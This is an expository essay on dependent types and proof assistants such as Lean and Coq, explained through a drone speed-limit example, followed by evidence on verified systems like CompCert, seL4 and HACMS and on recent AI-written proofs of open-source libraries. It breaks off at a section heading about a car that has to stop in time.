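| Statement | Type | A proof is |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | pairs | a proof of p and a proof of q |
| p or q | labelled alternatives | a proof of either one, with a label for which |
| if p then q | p → q | a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q |
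| for every a in A, B(a) | Π(a : A). B(a) | a function that turns each a into a proof of B(a) |
| for some a in A, B(a) | Σ(a : A). B(a) | a particular a and a proof of B(a) |
| false | the empty type | impossible |

For example, a proof of "if p and q, then q and p" is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the other order. In Lean this is `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, where the angle brackets build a pair. To check the proof, Lean confirms that `h.right` has type q and `h.left` has type p, just as it would check the types in a program that swapped two numbers. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a tutorial by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, teaches logic this way. It also offers another view for readers who doubt that a statement really is a type, in which Lean merely attaches a type to each statement as a coding trick, and the type has an element exactly when the statement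 is true. Lean checks proofs the same way on both views.

Logicians including Haskell Curry and William Howard discovered the correspondence, and the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built a working system on similar ideas. He began thinking about a formal checker for mathematics around 1967 and created the language Automath in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that worked. A colleague translated a whole textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath. Only 26 of the more than a thousand lines introduced something without a definition or proof, so a sceptical reader knew which lines to question.

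The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf developed the version of type theory, with Π and Σ types, from which several modern proof assistants descend, including Agda. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet were inspired by Automath when they developed the calculus of constructions, the basis of Coq (now Rocq). Lean uses a version of the same calculus. These logics are also programming languages, so engineers can write a program, specify it and prove it correct in one place, as Vajjha (2022) notes in *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control*, a thesis that applies Coq to algorithms for learning controllers.

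### A speed command with its own proof

Suppose that a drone's route planner requests a speed in whole metres per second, and that the drone must never command more than 20. The planner may be a large program that nobody fully understands. A short Lean function between the planner and the motors can enforce the limit:

```
def limit : Nat := 20

abbrev SpeedCommand := { v : Nat // v ≤ limit }

def clamp (request : Nat) : SpeedCommand :=
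  if h : request ≤ limit then
    ⟨request, h⟩
  else
    ⟨limit, Nat.le_refl limit⟩
```

- `def limit : Nat := 20` gives the name `limit` to the natural number 20.
- `abbrev SpeedCommand := { v : Nat // v ≤ limit }` defines the type of permitted commands. The part in curly brackets means "the natural numbers v such that v ≤ limit". An element of this type is a pair, consisting of a number v and a proof that v ≤ limit. Lean's reference manual calls it a subtype, and it differs from a Σ type only in that the second component is a proof instead of data.
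- `def clamp (request : Nat) : SpeedCommand :=` declares a function that takes any natural number and returns a permitted command. A reader who cares only about the limit can stop at this line.
- `if h : request ≤ limit then` compares the two numbers when the program runs. In the branch that follows, the name `h` stands for a proof that request ≤ limit.
- `⟨request, h⟩` returns the request unchanged, paired with that proof.
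- `else` begins the branch for requests above the limit. In this branch `h` is a proof that request ≤ limit is false.
- `⟨limit, Nat.le_refl limit⟩` returns the limit itself. `Nat.le_refl` is a library theorem that every number is less than or equal to itself, so `Nat.le_refl limit` is a proof that limit ≤ limit.

A request for 12 produces 12, and a request for 35 produces 20. The type checker covers infinitely many requests by checking two branches.

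If the programmer also writes `⟨request, h⟩` in the second branch, so that excessive requests go straight through, Lean rejects the program because `h` is a proof that request ≤ limit is false, and the pair needs a proof that it is true. If she reverses the comparison and tests `limit ≤ request`, `h` has the wrong type in the first branch. If she returns `limit + 1` in the second branch, then with a limit of 20 she needs a proof that 21 ≤ 20. No such proof exists, because that type is empty.

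The type also constrains the rest of the program. If the routine that drives the motors accepts only a `SpeedCommand`, a colleague who tries to send it a bare number from the planner gets a type error. Provided that nothing else can reach the motors, every command they receive is at most 20, whatever the planner does. This is the same kind of bound as the chess engine's list of legal moves, and the company can replace the planner without touching the proof. (The proof concerns the number in the command. Whether a drone with a strong tailwind actually flies at that speed is a question about physical motion.)

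A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy the type, much as a drone that never takes off satisfies the rule about its propellers. To exclude it, the programmer can put a second requirement in the type, that any request within the limit comes out unchanged:

```
def clamp' (request : Nat) :
    { v : Nat // v ≤ limit ∧ (request ≤ limit → v = request) } :=
  if h : request ≤ limit then
    ⟨request, h, fun _ => rfl⟩
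  else
    ⟨limit, Nat.le_refl limit, fun h' => absurd h' h⟩
```

The sign ∧ means "and", so each branch must now supply two proofs. In the first branch the output is the request, and `rfl` is the proof that a thing equals itself. In the second branch the new requirement starts with "if request ≤ limit", which is false there. The function receives a supposed proof `h'` that it is true, and `absurd` uses the contradiction between `h'` and `h` to produce whatever the type requires. A function that dropped to 0 whenever the planner requested too much would still satisfy this type, though another clause could exclude it. The type checker would also report no error if somebody had typed 200 for the limit.

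### Why proofs must terminate

An ordinary program may run forever, as a web server is usually meant to, but a program that serves as a proof must finish. *Recursive definitions in Lean*, an article by the Lean developers, gives the example of a function that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until some test yields a value of type A, and then returns that value. If A is the statement 1 = 0 and the test never yields anything, the function never returns. Its type is still that of a function that returns a proof of 1 = 0, and a type checker compares types without running the program to the end. Anything follows from a false statement, including 21 ≤ 20, so the programmer who returned `limit + 1` could use this function to get her clamp accepted.

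Lean's reference manual describes the danger as circular proof, in which a proposition is true because it is true. Lean therefore requires evidence that each recursive function stops. The easiest case is a function that calls itself only on a smaller part of its input, as `append` does when it calls itself on the list without its first element. The programmer can also name a quantity and prove that it shrinks at every call.

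No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so rules that accept only functions proven to stop also reject some harmless ones. Lean's manual gives the example of a function that counts down from n to 0. Lean rejects the function if it uses the test `n == 0`, because Lean fails to find a proof that it stops, but accepts it if the test is `n = 0`. The second test gives Lean a fact about n that it can use in the proof, rather than only a value of true or false.

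A drone's control loop has to run for as long as the drone is flying. The programmer can write the calculation for a single time step as a function that provably stops, prove the properties she needs about that function, and call it repeatedly from an outer loop marked `partial`. Lean compiles a `partial` function as usual but doesn't use its definition when checking proofs. It also accepts the function only if its output type has at least one element, so a `partial` function cannot prove a false statement such as 1 = 0.

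A more direct way to prove something false is to assume it. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, even a false one, and the proof checker will accept whatever follows from it. So anyone who receives a proof from a stranger should check which axioms it uses.

### What remains at run time

The compiled program that runs on the drone doesn't contain the proofs in `clamp`. According to a table in Lean's textbook, the compiler erases types and proofs completely. According to the reference manual, compiled code represents an element of a subtype exactly as it represents the underlying value, so a `SpeedCommand` is an ordinary number when the program runs. The program still makes the comparison `request ≤ limit` because it needs the result, but the motor routine doesn't have to repeat it.

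A user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* compared the instructions an older version of Lean compiled for two subtraction functions, one for bounded numbers with proofs attached and one for plain numbers. The instructions were nearly identical, and none referred to a proof.

Erasing proofs would change a program's behaviour if the program could inspect a proof and act on what it found. Proof assistants prevent this. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a program cannot return 12 for one proof of request ≤ limit and 13 for another. Coq keeps propositions in a separate kind of type called `Prop`, and Annenkov explains that a program can generally use a proof in `Prop` only to build further proofs. Coq can then extract the computational part of a development, without the proofs, as a program in another language such as OCaml. One project produced a JavaScript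 interpreter this way.

Both routes add a program to the trusted base, either the compiler or the extraction tool. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes this about the compiler. Lean also lets programmers replace a function with a faster, unverified version in compiled code. If they do, the drone runs code that the proof does not cover.

### Proofs from strangers

For most of history, people have checked proofs by reading them, and most readers have to trust specialists to check the hard ones. Barendregt and Wiedijk recall in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that twelve referees checked Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that most mathematicians have not followed it in detail but feel confident in it because the referees did. Proofs about software tend to be long and boring, so it is hard to find people willing to referee them.

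A computer doesn't mind, but somebody then has to check the computer program. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues that the last tool in the chain must be very simple, since otherwise each checker would need another checker behind it. Barendregt and Wiedijk named the resulting design principle after de Bruijn. As Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, a system that meets the de Bruijn criterion stores each proof in full, in terms of the basic rules of the logic, so that an independent program can check it later. The proof may take up several megabytes, but the checker only has to confirm that every step follows one of a small number of rules. (Isabelle and its relatives use a different design, and their developers dispute the need to store proofs.)

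People writing proofs use tactics, which are programs that search for proofs or fill in tedious steps. Tactics can be large, clever and full of bugs, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* stresses that nobody needs to trust them, because a tactic has to produce a proof in the basic language, which the proof checker then checks. Peano Lab's course page *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the same arrangement in a small teaching system. A faulty tactic there may leave the user waiting a long time or without a proof, but it does not give her a false theorem.

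The same goes for human authors and AI systems. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) quotes de Bruijn's 1991 remark that referees of such papers "need not bother about correctness" and can ask whether the result is interesting and new. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, reports that people now also ask whether the theorem the computer checked in an AI company's enormous proof is the one the company says it proved. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement to answer that, but doesn't have to read the proof.

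Computer scientists saw early on that this could work for software from untrusted sources. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee presented a method called proof-carrying code, described by Necula and Lee in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. It lets an operating-system kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, run machine code from a stranger:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, a specification that any outside code has to meet.
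2. The stranger sends machine code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof against the code it has received.
4. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the code at full speed, with no further checks while it runs.

The method needs no cryptography and no outside authority to vouch for the sender. A digital signature would establish who sent the code, which helps only if the kernel's owner has reason to trust that person. With a proof, the sender can be anonymous or malicious. Altering the code in transit will usually invalidate the proof, and if the proof still passes the check, the altered code still obeys the policy.

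The recipient must still trust the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proof-carrying code whose trusted base was fewer than 2,700 lines, about a tenth the size of those of competing systems. That is perhaps fifty printed pages, which one determined expert could read. Programs of that length can still contain bugs, and proof checkers have had some.

### Equality and upkeep

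Dependent types are hard work, and one of the main reasons is equality. The two rules for `append` passed the type checker on the assumption that the language defines addition by recursion on its first number. Lean's standard addition uses the second number instead:

n + 0 = n

n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

With this definition Lean rejects the first rule of `append`, because the rule returns a list of length m where its type requires length 0 + m. Lean cannot simplify 0 + m because m is unknown, and which equation applies depends on whether m is zero. The programmer therefore has to prove that 0 + m = m. If m is 0, the first equation gives 0 + 0 = 0. If m is k + 1, the second equation gives 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1, which is k + 1 if the claim already holds for k. In Lean this proof by induction is a recursive function that calls itself on k. The second rule of `append` needs a similar proof,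 and the programmer has to use both proofs inside the program to convert one type into the other.

Lean's textbook distinguishes two kinds of equality in this example. Expressions are definitionally equal if Lean can show by calculation that they match, as with 1 + 4 and 3 + 2. Other equalities are propositional and need a proof. Definitional equality is deliberately narrow so that an algorithm can check it. No algorithm can decide every propositional equality, although a computer can always check a proof of one. The same limit applies to specifications in general, so although tactics can find many proofs, no tactic can find all of them, and somebody has to supply the rest.

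Proofs also need maintenance. If the regulator raises the speed limit to 25, the programmer edits one line of the clamp and both proofs still work, since neither mentions 20. But suppose she instead changes the comparison from `request ≤ limit` to `request < limit`. The function still gives the same output for every input, because a request for exactly 20 now goes to the second branch and comes out as 20. Lean rejects the change anyway, because the first branch now has a proof that the request is strictly below the limit, while the pair needs a proof that it is at or below. Replacing `h` with `Nat.le_of_lt h` fixes this in a few seconds. In a development with thousands of proofs, such repairs add up, and Fedorin includes proof repair among the problems that designers of a mainstream verifiable language would have to face.

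Types like `Vec` are especially brittle. If a type mentions a function, the function's internal workings become part of the type, so swapping one definition of addition for an equivalent one can break programs elsewhere. Another chapter of Lean's textbook warns that each property also needs its own datatype and library. For example, the pairing function for ordinary lists doesn't work on `Vec`. For most purposes, the textbook recommends the style of `SpeedCommand`, which uses ordinary data and a separate, explicit proof.

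### Simpler type systems

Refinement types avoid much of this labour. A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition, which an automatic solver usually checks. The clamp's output would have the type {v : int | v ≤ 20}, and the programmer would write no proofs. The solver would check that request ≤ 20 in the first branch, which the comparison guarantees, and that 20 ≤ 20 in the second.

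Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues (2024) apply the method to controllers in *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types (Extended)*. One of their examples is a tank that must always hold between 1 and 19 litres. The tank drains 0.1 litres a second, and an open valve adds 0.5 litres a second. The controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, opening the valve when the level falls to 1.5 litres and closing it when the level reaches 18.5.

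The controller is safe, but the solver rejected it at first. The type required only that the level be between 1 and 19 litres, which allows a tank that holds exactly 19 litres with the valve open and overshoots at the next step. That state can never occur, because the controller would have closed the valve long before. The programmer has to think of a condition that rules it out and add it to the type: the level is at most 18.96 litres if the valve is open, and at least 1.01 if it is closed. The solver can then check without help that the next level is within the limits, since an open valve raises the level by 0.04 litres per step and a closed one lowers it by 0.01. It can also check that the new condition still holds after each step. The controller leaves the valve open only if the level was below 18.5, so one step later it is below 18.54, and it leaves the valve closed only if the level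 was above 1.5, so one step later it is above 1.49.

Chen and colleagues explain that the solver is certain to reach an answer only if the conditions stay within a restricted language, mainly equations and arithmetic on real numbers. Programmers can mention other functions in a condition, but the solver ignores what those functions do. Shao's complaint about automatic verifiers also applies to any solver that outputs no proof.

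Isabelle, in its most popular form, builds a powerful logic called higher-order logic on top of a simpler type system. Its types cannot contain a variable such as n, so there is no `Vec A n`. The programmer writes `append` for ordinary lists and then proves a separate theorem that the length of the result is the sum of the two lengths. The program compiles even if nobody proves the theorem, and since lengths are not part of types, nobody has to convert a list of length m into a list of length 0 + m. Someone still has to prove that 0 + m = m, but the automatic tools can then use it like any other fact.

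For the speed command, an Isabelle user could define `clamp` as a plain function from numbers to numbers and prove that its output never exceeds 20. She could also define a type of numbers up to 20, since that type contains no variable. If she chooses the plain function, her theorem covers only `clamp`. A colleague could still send the planner's request directly to the motors, so she has to prove a separate theorem about the whole program to rule that out.

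## Do verified systems fail less often, and what do the proofs cost?

The ideal way to test whether large verified systems fail less often than ordinary ones would be to have two groups of engineers build the same system, one with proofs and one without, and count the failures over years of use. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence comes from random tests, staged attacks and bug reports. For each failure, it matters whether the fault was in something the proofs covered.

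### Random tests of compilers

The most informative comparison concerns compilers for C, the language of most operating systems and of much flight software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing them with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs. Compiler bugs are hard to spot, because the faulty machine code may run to the end and produce a plausible wrong answer. The team therefore compared compilers with one another:

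1. Csmith generates a random C program that takes no input, calculates for a while and prints a number that depends on the final values of its variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program, and the testers run each translation.
3. If the printed numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and it is usually the one in the minority.

The first step is the hard one because the C standard gives no meaning to some programs, including any that read past the end of an array, and two correct compilers may treat such a program differently. Csmith has to avoid generating these programs so that each one it does generate has only one correct output.

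The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

That includes CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote and verified largely in Coq (now Rocq). They proved that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. In the version that Yang and colleagues first tested, however, the proof did not cover the front end, which reads the C text and works out what each expression means. Six of the bugs were there. One involved the expression

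−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true for every x. CompCert compared the two sides as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which cannot be negative, so −1 became 4,294,967,295 and the comparison was false. Leroy later extended the proof to cover such conversions.

Another fault was in the proof's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one of its instructions. As a result, CompCert sometimes generated that instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong code reached a processor.

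The proof did cover the middle end, the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers and none in CompCert. By early 2011, Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version after about six CPU-years (years of work by one processor). If all that effort had gone into a single version, the 3/n rule would support a claim of at most one wrong translation per two CPU-years of testing. The rule fits unusually well here because Csmith draws all its programs from the same distribution. Programs written by people have a different distribution, though, and the 2011 version of Csmith generated no floating-point arithmetic, which a flight controller uses constantly.

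This is good evidence that the proof prevented bugs, because all the compilers translated the same kind of random program, and the wrong code CompCert generated came from parts the proof didn't cover. The comparison is imperfect because CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than the most popular compilers, so it has fewer places to go wrong. John Regehr, who co-wrote the study, notes that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the x86 processor are right. He went back to comparing CompCert's output with that of other compilers instead of examining those descriptions.

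### Twenty-five person-years for one kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known verified program, and its developers recorded how much work the proof took. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing memory between programs and passing messages between them. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, according to Klein (2009).

The developers proved functional correctness, which is much stronger than the absence of crashes. An abstract specification describes how the kernel should respond to every request, and they proved that the C code always follows it. Klein writes that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". An engineer would recognise this predictability as a kind of trust in a machine. The team used Isabelle rather than dependent types, so the guarantee consists of separate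 theorems.

The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. No member of the team could keep it all in their head. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design, programming, and much research on new tools. At 220 working days a year, that is about one and a half lines of finished C per person per day. The group estimates that a second attempt would take fewer than ten person-years.

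The usual alternative for high-security software is also expensive. The group cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, which would be $8.7 million for seL4. At $200,000 per person-year, the whole seL4 project cost $5 million, and the group believes it provides more assurance than certification. Most software is neither certified nor formally verified, so for a typical company the alternative was to spend nothing on either.

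Testing and ordinary use had exposed 16 defects in seL4's C code before the team verified it, and the proof effort exposed another 144. More testing would presumably have caught some of those, but the ratio suggests that seL4 would have shipped with many more bugs without the proof. It is weaker evidence of how often the finished kernel fails, since there is no unverified version to compare it with.

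The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembler code and the hardware were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that a later extension covered the binary machine code. The project still tests the kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's own code is correct and so can't rule out bugs there.

Klein and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate how much work a proof would take before starting it. In their data, proof length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement, counting all the definitions it depends on. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a specification twice as large needs about four times as much proof, so it makes sense to verify a small kernel that can isolate larger, unverified programs from one another.

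### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tried this approach on aircraft. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 under the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

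A red team, professional hackers who attack a system with its owner's permission, first attacked the original software. Fisher told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the team had taken over all four of the programme's vehicles after spending a month on each, which she did not consider much effort. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a video of one such attack, in which the hackers entered a quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link, and flew it back to their own base.

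The engineers then replaced the software, using a method described in Cofer (2018). They specified which parts of the aircraft's software could communicate with each other, and wrote critical components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of security flaws. A verified microkernel, seL4 in the helicopter's case, enforced the separation between the parts. A tool then assembled the final system from the specifications, so that nobody could connect the parts wrongly by hand.

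The red team returned at the end of each phase. According to a magazine article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, it had six weeks to attack the helicopter and more access to the computer network than real attackers could expect, but it failed to disrupt the flight software. In a later test, the helicopter was attacked in flight. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some of its subsystems, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that they could not affect its safe operation. The quadcopter also withstood hackers at the DEF CON conference in 2021.

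The attackers did compromise the camera software, but the proof did not cover it, and the engineers expected hackers to take it over. The theorem was about how that software is isolated, so a program that controls the camera's share of the computer still cannot write to the flight controls' memory, just as a faulty planner cannot get a speed of 35 past the clamp.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. HACMS compared each aircraft before and after the work, without a control group, and the engineers changed the languages, the architecture and the operating system all at once. Rewriting the same software in a safer language and separating the camera from the flight controls might have stopped many of the same attacks without any proofs. The quadcopter's original software also came from hobbyists, so it was not very secure to begin with. Like any test result,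 the red team's failure shows only that these hackers found no way in during these weeks.

Darren Cofer, who worked on the aircraft at Rockwell Collins, went further, telling Aviation Today in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". No theorem in the programme was that broad. The red team found numerous vulnerabilities along the way, and an attacker with a GPS jammer or a stolen radio key would not need to break any property the engineers had proved. Fisher's summary, that formal methods can make systems significantly more secure than the current norm, fits the evidence better.

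### Faults at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues deliberately looked for bugs in three verified systems. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another even when some crash or messages go missing. Two of the systems, Verdi and Chapar, have proofs in Coq. The third, IronFleet, uses Dafny, a programming language that sends its proof obligations to an automatic solver.

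Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it. Some of them crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, the code that turned client requests into text for transmission did not handle separators properly, so a client could insert an extra command into a request, which the verified program then processed correctly.

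Three more bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could cause an incorrect program to be reported as verified. This was the closest the study came to finding a fault in a proof. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although bug reports for comparable unverified systems included several. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the proofs had apparently prevented errors in the most difficult part of these systems.

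The 16 bugs don't give us a failure rate, because the three systems were research prototypes with few users and Fonseca and colleagues were deliberately searching for bugs. The study does show where to look, since the faulty assumptions involved only a small fraction of the trusted base, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. A set of tests that the researchers aimed at those places could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

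The same thing happened in 2026 to a verified version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing it with random inputs revealed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can overwrite memory.

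In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is enthusiastic about proofs but writes that hearing a system is "formally verified" does not fill him with confidence, because people mean so many different things by the term.

An older failure shows how little distance there can be between the verified part and the fault. In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control the space probe Deep Space 1. Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had translated part of the program by hand into a system model and explored it with a model checker. They found five errors in how the program's simultaneous tasks worked together, and the developers corrected them. In flight, Remote Agent deadlocked anyway and failed to switch off the probe's engine when it should have. Two tasks had interfered with each other in roughly this way:

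1. The first task checks whether there is any news, and finds none.
2. Before the first task can go to sleep, the second task posts some news and sends a wake-up signal.
3. The signal has no effect, because the first task is still awake.
4. The first task goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already come and gone.

If the second task needs an answer before it can continue, both tasks now wait forever. The time between steps 1 and 3 is so short that the deadlock had never occurred in ground testing.

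The fault was in a part of the program that the engineers had not modelled or checked. It closely resembled one of the five errors they had found in 1997, so the method could evidently detect this sort of mistake, but they had not applied it to enough of the program. Mission controllers restarted the experiment, which went on to meet its objectives. For most of the history of formal methods, engineers usually left so much unverified because of the cost.

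### Proofs of 123 libraries

AI systems have very quickly reduced the work that proofs require. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about the balance checks of a blockchain, a shared financial ledger. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now expects such a proof to be mostly automatic.

The largest effort so far is a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI system, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs share.

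The project started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds random data into a piece of software and watches for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what Claude proved for 239 of these programs:

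for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x.

"Normally" rules out a crash, a memory-safety error such as a buffer overflow, and a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that the programmer wrote into the code to stop the program if something that should be impossible happens. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try them all.

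The system model describes a program that

- runs on a RISC-V processor, a type with a fairly simple set of instructions,
- does one thing at a time, with no parallel tasks,
- contains all the library code it needs in a single file, and
- has a fixed amount of memory and a Linux operating system that responds to requests as the model says.

Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's proof checker compared them with the stated properties. They came to about 180 million lines, or 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), that is about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. No person will ever read them, so users have to rely on the checker. (A checker that an AI system had also written would need scrutiny of its own.)

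Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Most compiler bugs in the Csmith study were found because somebody happened to generate a program that triggered them. A proof, by contrast, has to cover every path through the code, so the attempt gets stuck at any path that can't be shown to be safe.

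If Claude had to fix a library before it could complete the proof, the theorem applies only to the corrected version, and anyone still running the old one has no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for some that Claude failed to verify. The successes are therefore not a random sample of open-source software, and the programs Claude failed to verify may well have the most complicated code.

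### How the costs compare

Anthropic says the work took a few weeks, and its report lists fifteen authors. If all fifteen had worked on it full-time for six weeks, they would have spent less than two person-years, compared with 25 for seL4. This estimate excludes computing costs and any earlier work on tools, but the difference in human labour is still very large. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

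The two projects proved very different things. The seL4 theorem covers everything the kernel does, whereas a program can satisfy the no-crash property and still give only wrong answers. Suppose a drone uses a library to read the coordinates in its delivery instructions. If the library turns a latitude of 45 degrees into 54, it has not crashed or touched any memory it shouldn't, but the drone will fly to the wrong place. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning violations of the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the sort of failure that automatic tools detect. To rule them out, somebody has to write those rules down.

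For a few programs, Claude did prove more. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python's standard interpreter behaves. The researchers checked that description the way Csmith checks compilers, by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's interpreter and the standard one and comparing the results. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the rest were known edge cases.

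The guarantees also do not cover parallel tasks, misbehaving hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared library code when it starts, because these fall outside the system model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on other processors, x86 or ARM, and link them dynamically against glibc, a larger standard library than the one in the proofs. A user with an ordinary laptop therefore has good evidence that the source code is sound, but no proof covering the machine code on her disk.

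Extending the proofs to such a laptop is harder than it may seem. Leip compares two versions of a function that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. In the smaller standard library, compiled for RISC-V, it takes 14 instructions. The version that glibc selects for a modern x86 processor takes 316, with 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it heavily for speed. Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with another company, V12, began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof in Lean about runs of an x86 program from start-up to exit. The proof assumes one specific processor and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, as long as the program doesn't do certain other things first.

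Google DeepMind has proved deeper properties of a more important program, the main code library of the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how a team of AI agents wrote the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The theorems apply to the unmodified machine code for AArch64, the instruction set of most phones.

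These depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which Lean cannot check against anything. They are three times the length of seL4's C code, and would fill nearly 500 pages if printed as densely as the fifty-page proof checker for proof-carrying code. An agent helped to write the specifications under human guidance. A sceptical Signal user would have to read all 26,000 lines or find somebody who had.

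Only part of the work of verification has to be repeated for every program. Leip points out that the proof checker and the description of the processor can be built once and reused in later proofs. Each new program still needs its own statement of what it should do. In another experiment, an AI agent was given the requirements and then, without human help, took less than 30 minutes to write, specify and verify a program that executes all 47 instructions of the basic RISC-V set. RISC-V has a public manual that sets out what each instruction does, but a company that wants to verify its own delivery software usually has no such manual.

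Many companies will settle for less than a proof about their actual code. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that an AI system had translated one of the company's software packages into Lean after a couple of short prompts, and that this had led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the fixes but point out that such an exercise does not establish that the code is correct, because the proofs are about a system model that the AI wrote, which may differ from the code. Category Labs ruled out such a difference for its balance checks by proving that the C++ function it runs is equivalent to the system model. That is extra work, though AI systems can increasingly do it. Someone also has to decide what the balance checks should guarantee, and Tolmach and Klaus argue that this kind of work,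 specification, has now replaced proof as the bottleneck.

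## How are dependent types used to verify drones, robots and vehicles?

A car's position keeps changing while its computer is idle, unlike a blockchain's balances, which change only when a program changes them. If the car is travelling at 10 metres a second and its computer makes a decision every tenth of a second, the car moves a metre between decisions, and a proof about the program alone does not account for that movement.

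A hybrid system combines step-by-step computation with continuous physical motion. Its model needs rules for what the program does at each decision and equations for how the machine moves between decisions. The proof has to hold at every moment, including those between decisions, because a drone could rise above its permitted ceiling and sink back between two altitude readings, and a check made only at the readings would miss it.

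### A car that has to stop in time

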